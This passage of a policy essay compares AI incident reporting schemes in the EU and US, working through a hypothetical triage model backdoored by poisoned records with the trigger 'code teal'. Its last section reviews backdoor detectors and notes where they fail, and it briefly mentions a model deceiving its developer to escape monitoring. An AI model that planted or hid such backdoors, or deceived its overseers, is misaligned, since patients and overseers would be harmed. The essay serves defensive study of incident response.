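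In *AI-IRS*, a presentation on the same approach, Nimura (2026) argues that critical factors often lie outside any single organisation. He proposes common data formats and an early-warning network through which organisations could share signs of trouble. That would suit a poisoned public dataset, because the hospital that finds the backdoor may not know who else used the data.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, also builds on NIST's incident response guide, but its categories are less consistent. The summary of CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes model drift, data poisoning, algorithmic bias and deepfakes among the types of AI incident, a list about as broad as In-Q-Tel's. But the main text covers "AI security incidents" and sorts them into five groups. It classifies data poisoning as a data incident and a backdoor attack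 as a model incident, so the triage case belongs in both groups.

In the first stage of triage, CoSAI tells responders to confirm that they have a security incident and then choose an attack category. That works for the planted records but not for model drift, which appears in the summary but in none of the five groups. Responders consider harm mainly as a measure of impact, which helps them set priorities.

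CoSAI offers a sample playbook for detecting poisoning, which software can partly run. The software scans the training data for unusual labels or shifts in distribution, and then a person compares the results with known patterns of poisoning. This might well catch a record that describes a heart attack but has the lowest urgency label. The playbook covers only detection, but elsewhere in the framework CoSAI tells responders to remove poisoned data and return to a secure version of the model.

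Both approaches would keep existing incident response. In an abstract that NIST published for the May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity rejects two popular views: that AI is ordinary IT and existing plans already cover it, and that AI needs an entirely new model. He adds that recovery should repair systems and also produce evidence for governance. For the hospital, that could mean documenting which patients the poisoned model ranked, which a purely technical repair might leave out.

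### Should security reports be separate?

*Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the OECD's reporting framework lacks information that security teams need. To decide how widely to publicise a weakness, these teams need to know how easily an attacker could exploit it and how many people already know about it. A public warning does little extra damage if attackers already know about the weakness, but if hardly anyone does, it may be safer to keep it secret until developers have fixed the affected systems.

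The article also warns against forcing security practice on everyone else, since someone reporting a human rights violation or a robot injury shouldn't have to document an attack that never happened. It compares AI products to lettuce, which can kill people without an attack on the food supply.

The article offers three routes for the OECD framework:

| Route | What would happen to the triage case in June |
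|---|---|
| Leave security reporting out | The attack goes to a separate security system; the injuries could disappear from the harm record if the whole case moves |
| Add security fields that apply only to security cases | One report covers the injuries and the attack |
| Flag security cases for a parallel process | The harm report continues, and security staff open a compatible report of their own |

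The parallel process is closest to dual classification. The article adds that such a system needs clear escalation paths from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident", because a reporter may not know at first that an attacker was involved. Poisoning also needs a path in the other direction, because if a security team finds a backdoor in a model already in use, somebody has to check whether it has hurt anyone.

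The article's premise that "all security incidents are harm events" is harder to accept. The triage backdoor the tester finds in March is a security incident under both the 2014 Act and CISA's playbook, but the model never ranked a patient. If harm means more than damage to the model, the backdoor is a clear counterexample.

One way to defend the claim is to count damage to the model, or the cost of retraining it, as harm, which brings back the broad reading of "harm to property". The other is to define a security incident as something that must cause harm. That makes the claim true by definition, but the March discovery would then need another name. "Vulnerability" doesn't quite fit, because somebody has already carried out an attack.

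This affects the article's proposals because if a form shows its security fields only after an event qualifies as a harm incident, nobody can use them for a backdoor found before release. The OECD framework also accepts hazards, so the simplest solution is to add the security fields to hazard reports too. Even then, a reporter might decide that a deleted model is no longer a hazard, whereas a separate test for compromise would still identify the attack.

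The article separates accidental incidents from intentional ones "caused by an attacker". It classes the "Jewish baby strollers" search results as intentional, although it is unclear whether 4chan users planned them. A dual-classification rule avoids that question because it classifies incidents by authority instead of intent.

### A taxonomy for AI security incidents

In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) propose a reporting form specifically for AI security incidents. They asked 12 industry experts in areas such as red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), AI governance and market oversight what they wanted in a reporting scheme. They combined the answers with fields from existing databases and from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Four of the researchers refined the draft over several rounds of discussion, and three then tried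 it on incidents from existing databases. A final round of expert feedback led to no significant changes.

The form has 28 numbered fields in four groups, plus a link to related incidents and a space for comments. The triage case fits the form fairly well.

| Group | What the fields cover | Entries for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details | Identifier, reporter, organisation, date | One date or interval |
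| AI system | Model type and version, stage of life cycle, intended and actual use, sources of data, parameters and code | A predictive model fine-tuned on a public dataset |
| Incident | Whether testers found the attack or somebody exploited it, root cause, malicious intent, attack type, target, access, safeguards | Exploited; poisoning; an outsider used a stolen password |
| Implications | Breaches of regulation, harm, security property affected, risk to other systems | Two injured patients; integrity; other models trained on the dataset |

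Two of these fields are especially useful for poisoning. One records whether the developer used public data, where it came from and how the developer changed it, which is far more informative than the OECD's checkbox for training data. The other records whether the incident could affect other AI systems. The form also records harm and the affected security property separately, so it already has most of what a dual record needs. It doesn't record who the attacker was, which the researchers leave to future work.

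The definition behind the form is more restrictive. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if one of an AI system's three security properties is "actually or potentially affected" and someone or something suffers one of the OECD's four classes of harm as a result. The March discovery doesn't qualify.

Bieringer and colleagues say that "potentially" lets them include vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming. But the word applies to the compromise, and the definition still requires the event to lead to harm. If a red team finds a backdoor and nobody is hurt, the event doesn't meet the definition as written, even though the form has an option for attacks found in testing. They acknowledge that the wording may need work and suggest later restricting the definition to cases with identified harm. That would make it consistent but exclude more of the cases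 in which a security team can still prevent an injury.

Bieringer and colleagues also defend their proposal against the objection that reporting is unnecessary because there are so few real attacks. They reply that collecting reports early lets defenders prepare. They argue against relying instead on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue of software flaws, because it is too general and companies often withhold the models and data an entry would have to describe. Regulation could force companies to disclose more.

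A third objection is that existing AI incident databases could be extended to cover security. Bieringer and colleagues believe security needs specific attention but accept that this is possible. They also concede that the form's more than 25 questions could be a burden, and describe them as an ideal set from which others could choose a minimum.

The OECD.AI article reaches similar conclusions, but this isn't independent support. It thanks five of the taxonomy's six authors as collaborators on another paper.

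### What a dual record needs

A dual record has to connect the compromise to the harm without treating them as the same thing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general template for AI incidents with two features that would help. The body that receives the first report assigns an identifier, which links that report to the follow-up and final reports. Reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, so they can report before they have the full history.

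The template by Sidhu and colleagues has dates for the start, detection and end of an incident. For poisoning, the start could be when the data was planted, when the model was trained or when the first injury occurred. The template defines the end as the date when the system returns to normal. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template doesn't specify whether an incident ends when the system is repaired or when the harm stops. These can be years apart, since a hospital can withdraw a poisoned model in an hour but its patients' injuries may last for years.

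Suppose the hospital learns of the injuries in June but traces them to the planted records only in August. Its dual record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared identifier | The same number on the security report and the harm report |
| Compromise test | Yes: integrity, without authority |
| Harm test | Yes: two patients suffered lasting injuries |
| Dates of compromise | Dataset: January, known. Model: February, known |
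| Date the model entered service | April, known |
| Dates of harm | June, known for these two patients; unknown for any others |
| Dates of discovery | Harm: June. Compromise: August |
| Dates of containment | Model withdrawn: June. Dataset cleaned: August |
| Link between compromise and harm | Probable: the model gives low rankings to forms containing the trigger |
| Origin and spread of the data | A university's public dataset; other users not yet known |
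| Trigger | "Code teal", visible only to people who need it to check other models |
| Related records | Reports from the university and other hospitals |

The record needs two discovery dates because different people may discover the harm and the compromise months apart. With only one date, a reader couldn't tell whether the hospital had ignored a known backdoor from February to June or hadn't known about it.

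The shared identifier prevents an analyst from counting the two reports as two events, but it shouldn't merge the records of different organisations. The university had its own compromise in January, and another hospital with a poisoned model would have one too, so these cases need separate identifiers and a link between them. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

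Security and patient-safety staff could also disagree about the fields for the trigger and for related records. A security team may want to keep "code teal" secret until other hospitals have checked their models, while patient-safety staff may want to warn the public not to write it. The record can restrict who sees the phrase, but somebody still has to decide when a warning would prevent more harm than it causes.

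### Clear ownership or complete facts?

The best argument for exclusive categories is that everybody knows who is in charge. A hospital with a compromised model calls the security team, which follows one set of guidance. If the case has two labels, security staff and patient-safety staff could each expect the other to withdraw the model, and the delay could hurt somebody.

Exclusive categories also make counting simple, because the category totals add up to the number of events. Dual labels overlap, so an analyst has to subtract the cases that have both:

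events with at least one label = security incidents + AI incidents − events that are both

If ten hospitals have compromised models and one of those models injures patients, the total is 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 incidents. The formula leaves out events that are only hazards. The total is easy to calculate if the publisher reports the overlap, so counting is a much weaker reason than ownership to insist on one label.

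The label doesn't have to determine who is in charge of an incident. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. A hospital could appoint one incident commander to lead both teams when a case has two labels.

The best argument for dual labels is that each community keeps the facts it needs. Security staff need to know how the attacker got in, what the trigger is and which other models were trained on the data. Patient-safety staff need to know who was ranked wrongly and how badly they were hurt. A record with only one label could include all this in its description, but people choose forms, guidance and database searches by category, so facts outside the category are the most likely to go missing.

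Exclusive classification also requires someone to decide the cause before it is known. In June, the injuries look like an AI malfunction. In August, when the hospital finds the planted records, the case has to be reclassified as a cybersecurity incident, and whoever publishes the statistics has to revise them. Under a dual rule, the hospital adds a second label and the original one stays correct.

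The trial by Bieringer and colleagues gives modest evidence for letting different people answer the two questions. The three researchers classified incidents fairly consistently but disagreed about types of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Three people are too few to support a general rule, but the result suggests that a security specialist shouldn't have to judge harm alone.

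Dual classification means more work, especially if a small company has to complete a full security form as well as the OECD's 29 criteria. People may also leave the extra labels blank. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies but that none covers every incident. A compulsory record should therefore be short, perhaps just the two tests, the dates and the identifier, with detailed fields only where the answer to a test is yes.

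On balance, I'd separate the two jobs that labels do. A single lead should run the response, and the record should carry both labels.

 

That combination works only if the definitions are compatible. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can use several taxonomies side by side because they describe different aspects of an incident. Conflicting definitions cause problems because a definition determines what people are obliged to do. The compromise test and the harm test don't conflict in this way, since they define different terms.

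Some of the alternatives do conflict. The March discovery is an "AI cybersecurity incident" in NIST's proposal but not an "AI security incident" as Bieringer and colleagues define it, a difference few people would guess from the names. The June injuries are an AI incident under the OECD definition but not an AI-induced incident on the exclusive reading of NIST's proposal. If one government based reporting duties on the OECD definition and another on that reading of NIST's, the injuries would be reportable as AI harm only in the first country. NIST could avoid this by dropping the words "aside from compromise of security properties", and its two workstreams could still divide the work.

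## What happens where one event already triggers two reporting duties?

Split reporting duties require two reports on one event, each with its own trigger, recipient, deadline and content. If lawmakers attached a duty to each label in a dual-classification rule, a company could owe both a security report and a harm report on the same event. Companies in the European Union (EU) already face similar duties, since a cyberattack can require one report about the breach and another about the people it hurt. The EU's AI rules are adding more reports. The United States is moving the same way through a mix of state and federal law.

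### Six reporting duties

The main reporting duty in the EU's AI Act is in *Article 73* (published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit) and applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components in a water supply. A separate code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the Act.

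NIS2 is the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important services, including energy, water and health care. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the Act's reporting deadlines.

In the US, California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will apply to infrastructure operators once CISA's rule takes effect. In the table, "CSIRT" means a national computer security incident response team.

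| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Applies since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk category starts in December 2027 |
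| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident, or serious cybersecurity breach | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 2, 10 or 15 for harm, depending on its kind | Voluntary; published July 10, 2025 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Organisations in listed sectors | National CSIRT or other authority | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72; final report a month later | In force through national laws |
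| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturers, and some open-source organisations | National CSIRTs and ENISA, through one platform | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72; final report later | Applies since September 11, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developer | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
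| CIRCIA | Qualifying cyber incident, or ransom payment | Covered infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not in effect; the final rule was still under White House review on November 10 |

Most security deadlines are set in hours and most harm deadlines in days. A security agency wants to warn other possible victims while an attack is under way, so even an early, uncertain report is useful to it. A harm regulator usually needs to know whether the AI system contributed to the harm. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. Those 15 days can start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the provider could lose several of them if the deployer is slow to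 tell it.

Article 73 has formally applied since August, but probably nobody owes a report under it yet, because it covers high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk haven't started to apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted a regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed those rules without changing Article 73's own date. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

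Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply, whether or not anyone redesigns them. It may take years for Article 73 to produce enough reports to show how it works alongside the cybersecurity rules.

The code of practice and SB 53 each cover security and harm in one scheme, but in different ways. The code sets separate deadlines for reporting a cybersecurity breach and reporting harm, but both reports go to the AI Office, which can connect them. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving these models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

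California's SB 53 combines a security breach and physical harm in one trigger. According to Sidhu and colleagues, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers stolen weights before anybody gets hurt doesn't have to report the theft under that clause. Other incidents can qualify before any harm occurs. For example, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify if it does so outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition for its RAISE Act, so developers can apply one test in both states.

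### One attack, seven reports

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling AI software that keeps the pressure in water pipes within safe limits. In March an attacker exploits a flaw in the software, overrides the limits and wrecks a pumping station so badly that the water company has to rebuild it. The water company falls under NIS2. The software maker falls under the Cyber Resilience Act as a manufacturer and under the AI Act as a provider. If both companies learn of the attack at the same time and no exception applies, they must file these reports.

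| Deadline | Water company | Software maker |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Early warning under NIS2 | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 days | None | Serious-incident report under the AI Act |
| 72 hours | Notification under NIS2 | Notification under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Later | Final report under NIS2, one month after the notification | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act, within 14 days of a fix becoming available |

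That makes seven reports from two organisations, not counting any required if the attacker also took personal data. The software maker may add an eighth, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. Some of the content will differ, because the water company knows what happened to the town's supply and the maker knows which other customers have the same flaw. But all seven reports need a description of the same attack, and the people best able to write it are also working to stop the attack.

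The duties can also conflict over what to do with the software. A security team will normally want to patch or replace it at once. Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article counts corrective action as part of the investigation, so the restriction may cover a patch. The provider would be wise to preserve a copy of the compromised version and notify the market surveillance authority before patching, instead of using its full two days.

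### How the AI Act limits duplicate reports

Article 73 of the AI Act has two exceptions for companies that already report under other rules. Paragraph 9 applies to systems that the Act lists by use, if the provider is subject to EU rules with "equivalent" reporting obligations. Paragraph 10 applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of medical devices. In both cases, the provider's reporting under the AI Act is limited to breaches of fundamental-rights law, and deaths, injuries and damage are left to the other rules.

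The division is fairly clear for medical devices. If an AI system that reads scans misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules. If the same system breaches discrimination law because it works worse for one ethnic group, the AI Act report is still due. The exception leaves in place the part of Article 73 that a product-safety report is least likely to cover.

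Paragraph 9 is harder to apply because it doesn't say which rules count as equivalent. In the water example, the software maker could argue that its reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are equivalent, since they cover the same attack on the same product. If that argument succeeded, it wouldn't have to report the wrecked pumping station under the AI Act. The market surveillance authority would then depend on security agencies to pass on the information.

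"Equivalent" is probably better read as referring to the kind of event and information that a rule covers. A manufacturer would have to file a cybersecurity report when a flaw is exploited, even if the attack did no damage, whereas a report under Article 73 is triggered by harm. Either report may lack information that the recipient of the other needs. On this reading, the exception would remove the need for a second harm report, but a security report and a harm report would both still be required.

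The European Commission could settle the point in its guidance. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) records that, when the Commission published a draft in September 2025, it asked for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting regimes. The draft itself addresses this interaction, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, which runs to at least May 2026, lists the final version as unpublished.

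The July 2026 regulation added another way to avoid repeated reports, by changing who receives them. Some AI systems now come under the AI Office instead of national authorities. These include many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Their providers send serious-incident reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. An incident that affects users in ten countries would then need one report instead of up to ten.

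### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader law to simplify the EU's digital rules, also called the Digital Omnibus. It is separate from the regulation on AI that the EU adopted in July. It would create a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". A company would submit one report, and the system would send it to each authority named in the relevant laws. The Parliament's summary names three of those laws: NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance.

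ENISA would run the system under a new Article 23a of NIS2. Conventus Law, a legal news service, welcomes the proposal and expects common templates and longer GDPR deadlines to lower companies' costs.

Several governments disagree about the remedy. In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), an informal discussion document. According to one government's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), the six argue that a single entry point doesn't solve the problem of differing reporting rules. They would prefer to harmonise those rules and set up an information point to help companies understand them.

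The water example partly supports their argument. A shared portal would save the companies from typing the same description several times, but they would still have to work out which laws applied, whether the attack met each threshold and when each reporting period began. Lawyers do much of that work in the first day, and the portal would reduce it only if the laws used the same tests.

But a portal, unlike harmonised rules alone, could show several authorities that they are dealing with the same event, as a shared identifier would. For an event that is both a security incident and an AI incident, this may matter more than the time saved on forms, although none of the three laws in the Parliament's summary is about harm caused by AI.

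Some governments also see the portal as a security risk, because a single system holding reports about weaknesses across Europe would attract attackers, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026, proposed as a compromise that ENISA set up only an information point, and more than a dozen countries supported this. By June the Council's draft also included a new Article 23b for a "national entry point", which governments were due to discuss on June 15, according to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026).

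The Council agreed its position on the whole proposal on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The proposal isn't law yet because the Parliament has to agree too. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the Parliament's largest group paused talks there at one stage. For now, companies still have to report separately under each law.

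The EU already has a smaller working version. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the Cyber Resilience Act's platform had gone live. A manufacturer sends each notification once, and the platform automatically passes the information to the manufacturer's national CSIRT, to CSIRTs in other countries where the product is available, and to ENISA. In exceptional circumstances the authorities can delay the wider sharing, which matters if news of an unpatched flaw could help other attackers.

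This platform solves an easier problem than the proposed single entry point because it serves one law with one set of deadlines, and all its recipients are security bodies. In the water example, the platform would save the software maker from contacting each country's CSIRT, but the water company's NIS2 reports and the maker's AI Act report would still go elsewhere.

### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

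The US approach keeps the separate reporting channels but excuses a company from using one of them. Under CIRCIA, a company doesn't have to report an incident to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. CISA and the other agency must also have an agreement and a way to share the reports. Otherwise, the company must report to both agencies, even if the two forms are identical.

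This protects CISA from losing information, but it makes the exception depend on agencies negotiating with one another. It also leaves the meaning of "substantially similar" open to dispute. If an agency required a report within 72 hours but asked only about disruption to customers, CISA would have to decide whether it could do without details of how the attacker got in. A harm report submitted after 15 days would almost certainly be too late to qualify, whatever it contained.

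The exception covers only reports to federal agencies, so a frontier developer subject to both CIRCIA and SB 53 could not use its report to California's Office of Emergency Services to meet its duty to report to CISA.

None of this is in force yet. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It announced public meetings for spring 2026, postponed them because of a government shutdown, and held them in June. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) look for signs of the final rule in those discussions. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

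The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How well the rule fits them will depend on its final text, and at least as much on how many agreements CISA signs with other agencies.

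### Evidence on the burden

In September 2023 a council led by the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of the US government's overlapping cyber incident reporting requirements. It found 45 in force, administered by 22 agencies, and recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form. The count shows how fragmented the system was, but not how many requirements an ordinary company had to follow or how long the reports took.

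Progress since then has been slow. Many commenters thought CISA's 2024 proposal did little to align CIRCIA with other federal rules. They also feared that its broad definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, held its third panel on the subject. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* recounts that the panel again heard that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The testimony comes from people who bear the cost of reporting and have a reason to complain about it, but the overlap is easy to confirm from the rules.

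The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. An organisation would report only when it has a qualifying incident, and many may have none in most years, so that figure can mislead as a measure of the reporting burden. The burden of duplicate reporting depends on how many incidents meet more than one reporting test and how much of the second report repeats the first.

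That second quantity is probably more useful for policy. Suppose an organisation spends 30 hours on a security report and another 30 on a harm report about the same event, including 10 hours on facts already in the first report. A perfect shared form would save 10 of the 60 hours. The organisation would still spend the other 50 deciding whether each duty applied and collecting facts that only one recipient wants. These hours are invented, but an estimate that treated the whole second report as waste would overstate the savings.

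Better forms can help even without a new law. On November 9, 2026, CISA announced a more detailed reporting form. The form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's activity in terms from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. CISA expects this to help it recognise related attacks that would otherwise look like separate incidents. A shared vocabulary also lets a company reuse the same description in several reports. CISA didn't say in the announcement whether companies would use the form under CIRCIA.

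In its slides for NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) advises governments against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A 24-hour early warning avoids most of this problem if the recipient asks for very little, but not if it expects a root cause. FMF also warns against designing voluntary information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a reporting duty. A developer that tells its competitors about a suspicious dataset shows that it knew something by then. If a regulator could start a legal deadline from that message, the developer's lawyers might tell it to stay quiet until it was sure.

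### Medical devices

Medicine had separate safety and security reporting before AI did. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers report serious incidents involving their products (known as vigilance). Attacks on computer networks are reported under NIS2, and losses of patient data under the GDPR. In September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act added a fourth reporting duty, mainly for software sold alongside medical devices rather than for the devices themselves.

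In *Four clocks, one incident* (August 2026), privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou argues that the first report poses a greater practical risk than the timing of these overlapping duties. That report may become the official factual record, and regulators and customers may judge every later account against it. The four reporting clocks start at different times and for different organisations, so the company that writes the first account is often not the one whose later reports face the closest scrutiny.

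Her main example is the data centre. Suppose a data centre stores the readings that a hospital's monitoring software uses, and an intruder alters some of them. The data centre is likely to notice first, and NIS2 regulates it directly as digital infrastructure. Under the GDPR it is almost always a processor, which handles personal data on somebody else's behalf. But it has no vigilance duties under the medical device rules, even if it caused the incident, and no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for the devices whose data it hosts.

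The data centre might therefore report within a day that it had a brief intrusion with no known effect on patients. This could be honest, since its staff can't see the patients. A week later, the device manufacturer finds that a patient received the wrong treatment because of the altered readings. The manufacturer's vigilance report now appears to contradict the data centre's official report, and the manufacturer may have to explain why, although it had no part in writing the earlier report.

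Marking uncertainty clearly would reduce this problem. In an early warning, the reporter can state which effects they have checked and which they can't observe, so that "no known effect" doesn't become "no effect" in the next document. The labels that Sidhu and colleagues propose for dates (known, estimated or unknown) would work for harm too. Contracts could also require the data centre to tell the manufacturer as soon as it warns the authorities.

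Chatzitheodorou analyses the law, not reports that companies have filed. She published her analysis two weeks before the duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began, so it couldn't show how the four layers work together in practice. But the risk she describes arises whenever one organisation has to report a compromise before another has had time to look for the harm, so it doesn't depend on the newest layer.

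## Would split reporting duties work for a poisoned model?

When a poisoned model injures a patient, the hospital sees the injury, but the training data is kept by people who never see the patient. Split reporting duties therefore have to work even though no single organisation has all the facts. To test whether they would, suppose that a software company, instead of the hospital, fine-tunes the triage model that sends anyone who writes "code teal" to the back of the queue. The company uses the university's public dataset and sells the model to several hospitals.

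Suppose also that the law gives the university, the developer and the hospital these two duties.

| | Security report | Harm report |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | The organisation has specific evidence that somebody may have changed a dataset or model without permission | The organisation has reason to think that an AI system contributed to an injury |
| Recipient | The national cybersecurity agency, in confidence | The patient-safety regulator |
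| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Content | Source of the poison, trigger, affected versions | Who was affected, how badly, and which version of the model ranked them |

Both deadlines resemble ones already in EU law. A first report can be incomplete, as long as the organisation updates it.

### Who knows what, and when

| Date | What happens | Who learns what | Who can report |
|---|---|---|---|
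| January 11 | An outsider uses a stolen password to add 300 false records to the dataset | Nobody notices | Nobody |
| February 8 | The developer fine-tunes the model on the dataset | Nobody notices | Nobody |
| April 5 | The hospital puts the model into service | Nobody notices | Nobody |
| May 12 | The university finds the January login in its logs | The university knows that a stranger could edit the dataset, but not whether they did | University: security report with the dataset's name and the dates |
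| June 9 | Two patients with heart attacks write "code teal" and wait for hours | The hospital knows they were hurt, but not why | Nobody yet |
| June 11 | The hospital traces the delays to the model, stops using it and tells the developer | The hospital and the developer know that the model failed | Hospital: harm report on the two patients |
| August 3 | The developer finds that the phrase alone changes the ranking, and that 300 training records contain it | The developer knows the trigger and the source, but not whether anybody planted the records | Developer: security report with the trigger, source and affected versions |
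| August 5 | The university checks an old backup and finds that the records appeared during the January login | All three can now learn that this was an attack | University and hospital: updates to their reports |

The university's May 15 report contains the least information, but it is the only one that could prevent the injuries, because it is due 25 days before the two patients arrive. The report contains no trigger, so the agency can safely publish a warning that any copy of the dataset downloaded since January 11 is suspect. The developer could then retrain the model on a copy from December, if it had kept one, without having to find the backdoor. In the meantime, it could ask hospitals to rank patients by hand.

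The hospital's harm report, due on June 26, can't explain why the model failed. It is still useful because the regulator can ask other hospitals using the same version of the model whether they have seen unexplained delays.

### Could a company meet a 72-hour deadline?

The 72 hours run from discovery, not from when the model was trained, but a company must still report something useful within three days of suspecting a backdoor. Listing the affected versions mostly requires good records. Finding the trigger is much harder, especially if nobody has yet seen the model misbehave.

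Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way, and the scanner relies partly on this. It collects the fragments, picks out suspicious phrases and tests how each one affects the model's internal behaviour and output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the backdoor's output varied.

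Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter if backdoors are uncommon. Suppose 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, and a scanner catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. About 100 of its 109 alarms would be false. If every alarm started the reporting deadline, most of the reports the agency received would be about clean models.

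A newer method looks for the trigger in the model's parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models and looked for words whose treatment had changed far more than in ordinary fine-tuning. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. The method failed completely against two kinds of attacker who had adjusted the training process to hide the backdoor. Someone who can only add records to a dataset cannot make such adjustments, so the 14 successes match the triage case more closely.

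Model size is a bigger problem. Khilar's successes were on models with well under a billion parameters, and the paper makes no claims about much larger models. Khilar also cites a different detector that reads parameters. It separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Weak backdoors can also defeat detectors that score well in tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In one round, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker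 backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in another.

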